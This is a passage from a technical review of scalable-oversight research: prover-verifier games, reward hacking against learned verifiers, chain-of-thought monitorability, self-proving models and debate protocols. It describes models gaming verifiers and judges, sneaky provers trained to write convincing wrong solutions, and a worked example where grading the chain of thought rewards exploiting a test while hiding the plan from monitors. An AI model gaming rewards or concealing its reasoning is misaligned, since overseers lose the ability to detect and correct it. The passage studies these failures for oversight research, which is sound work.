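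Kirchner and colleagues say they were surprised that legibility to small models seemed to carry over to people. This is likely because both players began as models trained on human writing, including mathematics, and were reset to their original weights every round. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also discouraged private conventions. The training dynamics were similar when the researchers used models with no extra training on mathematics, but they report no human judgements from that version.

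One sample from Kim and Lee shows how a small verifier and a human reader could come to need different things from a solution. The problem says that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. After eight rounds, the model that rewrites solutions honestly gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the answer as 168. The sneaky version contains the same two steps and answers 126. Neither version shows the addition, which is the only step that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. The reader has to supply it, which is easy here but would not be in a hard problem. Kim and Lee describe the later solutions as shorter and more structured, but they ran no human study.

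Another approach is to reward outputs for resembling human writing. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines an automatic check of the answer with a discriminator, a model trained to tell the policy's outputs from human demonstrations. In three domains, this brought the outputs closer to human style and reduced exploitation of the automatic check, although training remained somewhat unstable. But human style doesn't guarantee that people will judge better. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

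### Later training against learned verifiers

Many models now learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or another model checks each output, often against a known answer. This resembles one round of the score-only game, because the verifier usually stays fixed and no prover plays the sneaky role. The main risk is reward hacking, where the reward rises while performance on the real task falls.

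In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied this for mathematics. Their verifier only has to decide whether an answer matches the reference answer, which is much easier than judging a solution without one. Rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones, mostly because of differences in format. The researchers therefore used a small language model to recheck the rejected answers. They compared an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of the same size that they had fine-tuned for verification.

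| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Best average score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| Off-the-shelf model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The precision and recall figures cover only answers the rules had not accepted. The fine-tuned verifier was better on both measures, yet training against it gave almost no gain over the rules alone. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned verifiers could be more vulnerable to reward hacking despite their higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include any later damage.

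In separate tests with meaningless text, verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool. Verifiers that give a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a training run against one of them showed no reward hacking. Like the 2024 attacks, these tests cover only the exploits that someone tried.

A stronger verifier also helps on tasks without a single right answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a verifier to decide which criteria on a list each response met. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The model trained against the weaker verifier peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the model trained against the stronger one was still improving at its last checkpoint,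 where it scored 0.316. However, the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the stronger verifier had newly credited.

False acceptances do not always ruin training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites Rad and colleagues, who found that verifier errors change how long training takes but not its outcome, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It contrasts this with Egashira and colleagues' finding that systematic errors can make training stall or collapse.

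The formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model helps explain the milder results. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 3% of the time, and a wrong answer that it rejects the rest of the time. Correct answers and accepted wrong answers earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at ten to one however far training goes. With a very weak penalty, both rates roughly triple, to 91% for correct answers and 9% for accepted wrong answers.

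This calculation treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* argues that sharing weights can suppress or amplify reward hacking. For example, an exploit that works on many problems can spread to others, but what the model learns from other problems may override an exploit that works on only one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls, and proposes a correction that uses true labels for a sample of responses. In a simplified setting, the correction reduced exploitation and made correct answers more frequent. Checkability training uses true labels for a similar purpose, training each new verifier on the previous provers' errors.

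*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the harm from training against a flawed verifier. Models had to explain the decisions of rules written as code, so an exact verifier could score every attempt alongside the flawed verifier that supplied the reward. An overly lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every replication run, significantly in most, and a different overly lenient verifier lowered it even more. The results cover four-billion-parameter models and one training method.

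Some groups have repaired or trained verifiers in response to exploits. During reinforcement learning on the agent tasks in *Gaia2* (2026), the agent learned to write outputs that overwhelmed the language model judge. The researchers added a general style check and saw no further reward hacking in follow-up runs. This was in effect one round of the prover-verifier game, with people finding the exploit and correcting the verifier by hand.

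*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) automates the search with a generator that tries to write convincing wrong steps. The generator gets −1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong step that the verifier catches, so a wrong step always gets a higher reward than a correct one, as the theorem's alignment condition requires of a sneaky prover. An algorithm labels the steps by comparing them with a reference solution. It could label an unusual but valid step as an error, which would train the verifier to reject such steps.

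### Legibility on harder problems

School mathematics is a narrow test of legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave a weak model longer and longer opening parts of a trace and asked it to finish the problem each time. The weak model's average accuracy measures how useful the reasoning is to a less capable reader.

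More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh of twelve for usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models, at 70%, and ranked first for usefulness. The models differ in many ways besides how strongly their training rewarded correct answers, so the correlation doesn't establish that rewarding correct answers makes reasoning less legible.

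The two weak readers, with 3.8 billion and about one billion parameters, ranked the twelve models in much the same order. This suggests that legibility to one small model often carries over to another, but it doesn't show whether legibility carries over to people. Usefulness helped predict how well weak models could verify traces in mathematics and logic, but less so when the reasoning depended on facts. The usefulness scores come only from traces that reached the right answer, so a high score doesn't show that a weak reader would detect a convincing error.

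Zhang and colleagues used graduate-level science problems from GPQA Diamond and expert-level problems from Humanity's Last Exam to test a verifier that can ask questions. One language model defended an answer while another challenged it. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the prover had instructions to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of the defences. No people took part, so these simulations can't show how often a human checker would make a mistake.

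## The accuracy cost of checkable answers

Checkability training kept the helpful prover's solutions readable but left it less accurate than a prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee report that the helpful prover scored 60% on school mathematics and the other prover 80%, so training for checkability led to about a quarter fewer correct answers.

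The equilibrium theorem for written solutions predicts no loss of accuracy, because at equilibrium the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution it sends. A prover that solves only 60% of problems fails Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness on the other 40%, however good the verifier is. The prover trained only for correctness also failed on 20% of problems, so making answers checkable accounts for only half of this shortfall.

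### Where the accuracy goes

In the theorem, the prover decides whether its solution will be correct. A real model often can't determine whether its solution is correct, and can only choose a method that is right more or less often.

Suppose a prover can write in two styles. The tangled style is right 80% of the time and gets a score of 0 from the verifier. The tidy style is right 60% of the time and gets a score of 1. The gated reward, which pays the score for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one, gives the helpful prover these averages:

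- Tangled: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4
- Tidy: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

The prover therefore chooses the tidy style and gives up 20 points of accuracy, even though the gated reward meets both of the theorem's conditions. The alignment condition guarantees that any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one, but it doesn't determine how much extra risk of being wrong a prover should accept for a better score. In this example, the prover would choose the tangled style only if the penalty for an incorrect solution were greater than 3.

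The correctness-only prover developed a tangled style, solving each problem in several ways. This can raise accuracy. If one method is right 70% of the time and three such methods make independent mistakes, at least two of the three are right 78% of the time. A prover that must also convince a verifier may have to drop the extra methods.

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the tax, because in their experiments the same text had to serve as both the prover's working and its proof. The size of the tax also depends on when the correctness-only training stops. Stopping earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible prover for comparison, although they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. They suggest training one model to find the answer and a second to turn its working into a justification that people can follow.

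### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee turned this suggestion into the decoupled prover-verifier game, which has its own theorem. A solver, trained for correctness and then fixed, writes a solution to each problem. A translator rewrites the solution for the verifier in one of two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator must argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

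Their definition of completeness is narrower than Kirchner and colleagues'. It requires only that the verifier give the prover's solution a score of 1 whenever the prover's answer is correct. The definition of soundness is unchanged.

Here the prover consists of the solver and the faithful translator. Completeness now applies only to problems the prover gets right. A prover that is always wrong and a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy both definitions, so a useful system also needs an accurate solver and a translator that preserves the solver's answers.

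Let t(x) be the faithful translation for problem x and t′(x) the sneaky one. Let f(x, z) be 1 if the solution z has the same final answer as the solver's, and 0 otherwise. The translator's reward is

R_T = ½ E[ r(v(x, t(x)), f(x, t(x))) ] + ½ E[ r(v(x, t′(x)), 1 − c(x, t′(x))) ]

This reward differs from the original prover's reward only in the first term, where f replaces the correctness c. The function r meets the same alignment and score conditions as before, and the verifier's loss still compares its scores with the truth.

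Kim and Lee prove that the verifier and the two translators form a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and both completeness and soundness hold. As in the original theorem, they prove one direction by constructing a suitable sneaky translator instead of covering every possible one.

### What the proof does with a wrong answer

If the solver is right, the proof is much the same as in the original game. If the solver is wrong, both translators are trying to get an incorrect solution accepted.

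Suppose the solver answers 24 to the pens problem, where the right answer is 8. Let the reward be 1 + v for a role-aligned solution and 0 for a misaligned one. The first half of the proof assumes faithfulness, completeness and soundness, and shows that no player can do better:

1. The faithful translator sends a solution that ends in 24. By soundness, it scores 0 and earns a reward of 1.
2. Any other solution ending in 24 would also score 0 and earn 1.
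3. A solution ending in 8 would break faithfulness and earn 0, even if the verifier accepted it.
4. The sneaky translator also earns 1 from an incorrect solution and would earn 0 from a correct one.
5. The verifier correctly rejects both translations, so its loss is zero.

The second half starts from an equilibrium, where the verifier's loss is zero for the same reason as in the original game. At equilibrium, the faithful translator can't be changing the answer from 24 to 8, because it could raise its reward by changing it back. If the verifier gave any incorrect solution a score above 0, the sneaky translator could raise its reward by sending that solution. Soundness therefore depends on the sneaky translator, because it can produce solutions for every wrong answer, while the faithful translator can produce them only for the solver's answer.

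The translator must not change the solver's answer, even when it detects a mistake. If it calculates that four packs cost £8, it must still write up the solver's answer of £24 as well as it can.

### A solver that is right on 57 of 100 problems

Suppose the solver gets 57 of 100 problems right. At equilibrium, the verifier receives two translations of each problem:

| Solver's answer | Problems | Faithful translation | Sneaky translation |
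|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | Right answer, accepted | Wrong answer, rejected |
| Wrong | 43 | Solver's wrong answer, rejected | Wrong answer, rejected |

The verifier accepts 57 of the 200 translations and rejects 143. Users would see only the 100 faithful translations, and would get 57 accepted answers, all of them correct, and 43 rejected ones. They would know which answers to trust, although the system is no more accurate than the solver alone.

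At equilibrium, the verifier can have zero loss even if it rejects every correct solution to the 43 problems that the solver gets wrong. No translator sends such a solution, because a correct answer would be misaligned in either role. If a better solver later solved 13 of these problems, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the old verifier accepts any of the new answers. Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition, by contrast, the verifier must accept at least one correct solution to every problem.

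Kim and Lee's training procedure reduces this difficulty by sampling 16 solver solutions to each problem. If the solver has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is an 81% chance that the verifier gets at least one correct solution to learn from.

### Accuracy in the experiment

Kim and Lee tested the game on 16,000 school mathematics problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translators. As in their replication of checkability training, the solvers and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifiers from Qwen2-1.5B. They trained the solver only on whether its final answer was correct, then ran eight rounds of the decoupled game. The table gives accuracies on 1,024 test problems, with the ordinary prover from the replication as the comparison.

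| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator reduced the number of correct answers in the test set by one. It kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers in 1,024.

The faithful translator can preserve accuracy just by copying a number, because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. It is harder to make right answers acceptable to a verifier that also rejects wrong ones. If the verifier accepted only 40 of 57 right answers, the other 17 would be lost to rejection instead of to solver errors. Kim and Lee don't report the shares of right and wrong test answers that the final verifier accepted, so the size of this loss is unknown.

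The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven. The gap of 34.6 points is far too large to be sampling error, but decoupling isn't its only possible cause. The solver trained on correctness alone for up to eight passes through the data, while the ordinary prover divided its training between two roles and started again from the base model every round. The ordinary prover also had to write its proof without first working out the answer in a separate text. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this missing reasoning step could be another main cause of the tax. A better baseline would be an ordinary prover that could reason privately before writing its proof and had the same total amount of training.

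Both starting models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. It is also unclear how much the decoupled game improved legibility, because there was no human study.

### A training reward that differs from the theorem's

Under the theorem's reward, the faithful translator makes the solver's wrong answers as convincing as possible. This does no harm if the verifier is sound. But the faithful translator is the one people actually use, and it can lead an imperfect verifier or a human reader to accept the solver's mistakes.

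Kim and Lee's training reward works differently. The faithful translator writes four translations of a solution, and the verifier's scores for them are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A translation gets a reward of −2 if it changes the answer or if its score is average or below. Otherwise, its reward is its rescaled score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong. The table shows a batch of four faithful translations.

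| Verifier's score | Rescaled score | Reward if solver is right | Reward if solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −1 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the most convincing translation earns less than the second most convincing one, which violates the theorem's score condition. But both earn more than the two unconvincing translations. This is true of any batch of four with different scores, because a rescaled score can't exceed √3, or about 1.73. The reward therefore favours translations of wrong answers that are slightly more convincing than average. To discourage convincing errors consistently, the reward would have to drop the −2 for below-average scores when the solver is wrong.

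The faithful translator isn't told whether the solver was right. If the solver is right with probability p, an above-average rescaled score of u earns the translator (2p − 1)u on average. If the translator can estimate p, it therefore gains by being more convincing when p is above 1/2 and less convincing when p is below 1/2. In principle, this could teach it to show the reader how likely the solver is to be right. But it trains on the same problems as the solver did, and the solver is probably right more often on those than on new ones, so the translator may see too few mistakes to learn this well.

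The verifier loses little from the change, because the sneaky translator can still argue for the solver's wrong answers. The translator's prompt lets it either follow the solver's reasoning or write its own flawed solution.

### Pressure on private reasoning

Another advantage of separating the solver from the translator is that nobody has to train the solver's reasoning to be convincing. Many current language models write a private chain of thought before their answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

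A reward that depends on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Suppose a model can always earn 1 point on a programming test by exploiting a flaw in the test, while an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time. A grader reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.5 if the model writes about the exploit.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the grader | Average reward with the grader |
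|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exploit, with the plan written down | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exploit, with the plan left out | 1 | 1 |

When the grader is used, the model gets the most reward by exploiting the fault without stating its plan. If the grader is removed, the model gains nothing by leaving the plan out, so a monitor that doesn't affect the reward is more likely to find the exploit. The developers can then fix the test.

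The same reasoning applies to checkability training. Its sneaky role rewards a model for writing flawed reasoning that looks sound, which anyone monitoring its private reasoning would not want it to practise. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on the chain of thought could reduce accuracy and make a model more likely to hide its intentions, which is another reason for the separate translator they suggest.

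OpenAI gives a similar reason for expecting private reasoning to be informative. According to its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model that it can think anything in its private chain of thought without punishment. This holds only if the graders can't read the chain of thought. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI examined training runs in which some graders had read chains of thought by mistake, and warned that such grading may teach models to write misleading reasoning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability.

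On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The accidental grading shows that a developer can unintentionally fail to follow this recommendation.

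Kim and Lee's solver fits the guideline because its reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier reads only the translation. The separation is weaker when a single model writes both the private reasoning and the public answer. The same weights produce both, so training the answer to be convincing could also change the reasoning, even if no grader reads the reasoning.

Leaving the chain of thought ungraded doesn't keep it readable either. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correctness, with no verifier, and its solutions still became largely unintelligible late in training. A developer who hides the chain of thought from graders removes one incentive to write misleading reasoning, but may still end up with reasoning that nobody can follow. The translator has to preserve only the solver's answer, so a monitor can use the translation to check whether the answer is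 right, but not to find out how the solver reached it.

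## Guarantees from a fixed verifier or from competing provers

A researcher can test a trained verifier by attacking it, but has no proof that it is sound. Other designs come with such a proof. One uses a checker that a person has written and shown to be correct. Others have a second prover compete with the first, or have a person carry out checks that a false claim is likely to fail. These proofs cover different provers and rest on different assumptions.

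### A verifier written by hand

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the Self-Proving models in Paradise's lecture slides. Only the prover learns. The verifier is an ordinary program, written for one type of question and fixed before training begins. The prover gives an answer and responds to any queries from the verifier, which then accepts or rejects. The guarantee requires a prior proof that the verifier has no completeness error and a soundness error of at most s. Soundness then holds for every input, even against provers with access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power.

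The main example is the greatest common divisor. Suppose the model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both inputs and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides this difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model instead output 1, the division check would pass, because 1 divides everything. But adding or subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53, so no proof could make the result equal 1. In this example s is zero.

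Amit and colleagues measure the model by its verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer and proof on an input drawn from a given distribution. A model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s over the same distribution. Verifiability is an average, so the model may fail on some inputs, but soundness holds for every input. If the model is poorly trained, many of its answers lack a valid proof, and the verifier rejects them.

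A fixed verifier is the limiting case of a verifier that commits first, because the verifier class contains a single strategy. The equilibrium theorems rely on the prover to find every flaw in the verifier, but here a mathematical proof has already ruled out such flaws. The theorems also assume that a zero-loss verifier is available, while here someone has to build it before training starts.

### Training the model to prove its answers

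In Transcript Learning, the model imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. Each update makes it more likely to reproduce the prover's side of a record exactly. The chance of an exact match is a lower bound on verifiability, because the verifier accepts any copy of an accepted exchange. The bound can be loose because it counts only exact matches. For example, if the record contains 1 and −1, the bound excludes 4 and −5, which also prove that 53 is right, since 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 = 53.

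Amit and colleagues prove that 4C²B²L²/ε² records are enough for an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε. C is the largest number of tokens in a record, B bounds the size of a good model's parameters, and L bounds how quickly the model's log-probabilities change with its parameters. Doubling the maximum record length therefore quadruples the bound. The theorem assumes that the chance of an exact match is a concave function of the parameters, so that gradient ascent can't get stuck on a lower peak, but this assumption doesn't generally hold for neural networks.

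The records can come from an efficient honest prover if there is one. If proofs are hard to find, one can sometimes start with a proof and construct the input from it. For example, multiplying the factors 83 and 97 gives the input 8,051, with the factors as its proof. Amit and colleagues warn that the model may then learn patterns in how the inputs were made instead of a method that works on other inputs.

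Their other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, doesn't need records. The model writes its own answer and proof, and is updated only if the verifier accepts. On average, these updates follow the gradient of verifiability. A model that never produces a valid proof learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues suggest using Transcript Learning first. They do not prove that this method converges.

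They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a later version of the same method, with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model can exploit a flawed verifier, but if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (s = 0), the model can earn more reward only by proving more right answers.

### The experiment on greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

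| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, 38.5% of the model's answers were right but had no valid proof. The verifier rejected 39.7% of all answers, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right. An accepted answer was certain to be correct, but a rejection was very weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

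Verifier feedback took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, whereas the other two methods took 100,000 iterations. The size of its effect is unclear because the paper's numbers conflict. Verifiability rises from 60.3% to 78.3% in the results table but from 40% to 79.3% in the text, and a figure caption gives a starting value of 48%.

For the last row, the model learned to write out the first few steps of the Euclidean algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors, before giving its proof. A simple program removed these steps before the proof reached the verifier. However many steps the training data included, the model proved its answers for more pairs than the algorithm could finish in that many steps, so it did more than carry out the steps it was trained on.

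An ordinary program can find greatest common divisors and their proofs almost instantly, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn to supply proofs. The method also needs a separate model for each type of question. In principle, it applies to any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, but someone has to state the question formally, and finding the proof may take more computation than any real prover can do. Amit and colleagues point out that their definition also covers models that write proofs for proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof.

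### Provers that select features

A learned classifier can serve as the verifier if it trains with two provers that have opposite aims. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen et al., 2024) studies this design, which Amit and colleagues describe as an interaction between a learned feature selector and a learned feature classifier. A cooperative prover selects part of an input, such as a patch of a picture, to help the classifier recognise the right class. An adversarial prover selects features to mislead it. The names Merlin and Arthur come from complexity theory, where Merlin is a prover with unlimited computing power and Arthur is a verifier with limited computing power.

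A simple case shows what kind of bound is possible and why the provers' relative strength matters. Suppose half of all pictures show a boat, and the cooperative prover always uses the same feature to convince the classifier of this. Let ε_c be the share of boat pictures on which it fails, and ε_s the share of other pictures on which the adversarial prover gets the verdict "boat". At least 1 − ε_c of the boat pictures contain the feature. If the adversarial prover finds the feature wherever it occurs, at most ε_s of the other pictures contain it. A picture with the feature therefore shows a boat with probability at least

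(1 − ε_c) / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

With both errors at 5%, this is 95%, so the feature is real evidence of a boat and not just a private signal the provers agreed on.

If the adversarial prover finds the feature in only one in α of the other pictures that contain it, the feature could occur in up to a fraction αε_s of the other pictures, so αε_s replaces ε_s in the formula. With α = 10, the guarantee falls from 95% to about 66%. The bound allows for an imperfect adversarial prover, but it requires a limit on how much worse that prover is than the cooperative prover at finding the feature.

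When there are many features, even a perfect adversarial prover does not guarantee that a convincing feature is evidence of the class. Suppose there are 100 convincing features, and each boat picture contains exactly one of them, in equal shares. Of the other pictures, 1% contain all 100 and the rest contain none. The adversarial prover succeeds on only 1% of these other pictures. But each feature occurs in 1% of boat pictures and 1% of the others, so on its own it is no evidence of a boat. A general bound must also limit how far misleading features can concentrate in a few pictures.

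### A debate in which the prover leads

Debate also uses competing provers, but the judge follows fixed rules. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues designed the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to fix a weakness of earlier debates, in which one player splits a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. Suppose a dishonest player claims that a several-hundred-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The player divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no divisor. The opponent can learn from a quick primality test that one of the ten claims is false, but neither player can work out which.

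In the new protocol, the opponent is an estimator, which only has to give probabilities. It can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover then picks a claim to examine further and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. If the prover can't tell which range contains the divisor, the claim it picks is true nine times in ten, as estimated, so predicting an error in either direction gains it nothing on average.

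The full protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers "yes" or "no" to the original question, and the estimator gives the probability that "yes" is right. The prover is more likely to receive a small initial reward if the estimate favours its answer.
2. The prover splits the current claim into q smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover earns a reward if it correctly predicted whether the estimate for the current claim was too high or too low compared with what the new estimates imply. A wrong prediction costs it.
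4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the players repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the new estimates.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rewards grow each round, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the human judgement.

Let d be the number of times the prover can split a claim, and let V = 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

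- Completeness: if the argument meets the stability condition below and the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly, an honest prover earns at least V on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that limits the prover's average payoff to cV + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that extra computation makes smaller.

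A prover that leads can therefore get about V by being honest. If it answered only 60% of questions correctly, the estimator's best response would limit it to about 0.6V. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that in every approximate prover-led equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The tolerance ε covers small departures from optimal play, rare questions on which the assumptions fail, and η.

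In the 2021 game, a prover that led did best by sending nothing. It always argued for "yes", so sending a proof for some inputs would have made its silence on others a sign that the answer was "no". In the debate, the prover can earn a reward for answering "no", so it never has a reason to hide the truth. The verifier in the 2021 game followed and adapted its verdicts to the prover's strategy, whereas the debate's payoff rules are fixed before either player moves. The judge moves first, then the prover, then the estimator, so the trusted party still commits first. The estimator moves last because the soundness proof builds the estimator's strategy from the prover's.

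### When small errors don't add up

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the errors are correlated in the worst possible way.

Suppose six of nine studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies support it. This conclusion is wrong only if at least two of the six were misjudged. The expected number of errors among the six is at most 6ε, so at least two errors occur with probability at most 3ε, and ρ is 3. In a mathematical proof with nine essential steps, however, one error invalidates the proof. If no two errors ever occur together, the conclusion is wrong with probability 9ε, so ρ is 9.

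With d = 3, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of 1/81 in the stable case but only 1/6,561 in the other. The estimator must keep η well below this payoff, and the bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², so the bound is 6,561 times larger in the second case. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for nine smaller claims, so each split must produce only a few claims.

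An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the overall error probability of each claim, as above. Only completeness depends on stability. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true answer, it may lose the debate, but instability doesn't help it win with a false answer.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs one by gradient descent, but each step uses the true answers to the smaller claims, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has worked, but a high payoff could also mean that the estimator is weak, much as a low verifier loss can mean that the prover hasn't searched hard enough. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and it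 assumes that the final human judgements are correct.

### A person who carries out the checks

Real people make mistakes even when they know what to check. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in a protocol in which a person questions a language model about a fixed claim. The person needs two numbers before the review starts. One is q, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. The other is c, a lower limit on the chance that the person executes the check correctly. Even if every botched check lets a false claim pass, the chance of a pass is at most

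q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or the round limit is reached first. The first theorem guarantees that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. This is because the evidence for a false claim can't grow on average from one round to the next. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where someone who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

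The other theorem concerns true claims. Let a be the least probability that an honest model gives an adequate response in each round. If the evidence can reach the threshold in K rounds, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ, or the corresponding product if the probabilities differ between rounds. More checks therefore protect against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to be rejected. The table assumes c = 0.98, a = 1 and δ = 5%.

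| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 30 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3.5% | 90% |

The top row applies to the conference schedule if the schedule has ten requirements. Checking each of the ten once would be better than drawing them at random. A bad schedule would then pass with probability at most 2%, and a good one with probability at least 82%. With δ = 5%, drawing at random takes about three times as many checks as there are requirements, however long the list is, unless a bad schedule is known to break several requirements at once.

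Random checks are more useful when each one tests the whole claim. Freivalds' check, for example, tests a claimed product C of matrices A and B without multiplying them. The person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one direct multiplication, giving the person the same total effort for both. They aim for at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections.

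| Review | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet both targets, but the figures depend on the assumed mental difficulty of each task. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed difficulty of the direct multiplication, it also meets both targets, with 3.4% and 96.6%.

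The person can also ask follow-up questions based on the model's answers, as long as they keep making random checks too. If each round has a 50% chance of using a check that exposes a false claim half the time, the round exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4, even if the follow-up questions reveal nothing.

The condition on c is the hardest to meet because the limit must hold after any conversation and any response from the model. A person's reliability can fall as the prover improves, as it did for OpenAI's contractors. This is much less likely when the person is comparing two times in a schedule than when they are judging a paragraph of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues do not measure c.

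### The price of each design

| Design | What the proof gives | Provers covered | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Proving models | The verifier rejects wrong answers to every input, with error at most s | All | A formal checker for each type of question |
| Merlin-Arthur classifiers, in the boat example | The selected feature is evidence of the class | Cooperative provers that are not much better than the adversarial one | An assumption about the provers and about how features occur together |
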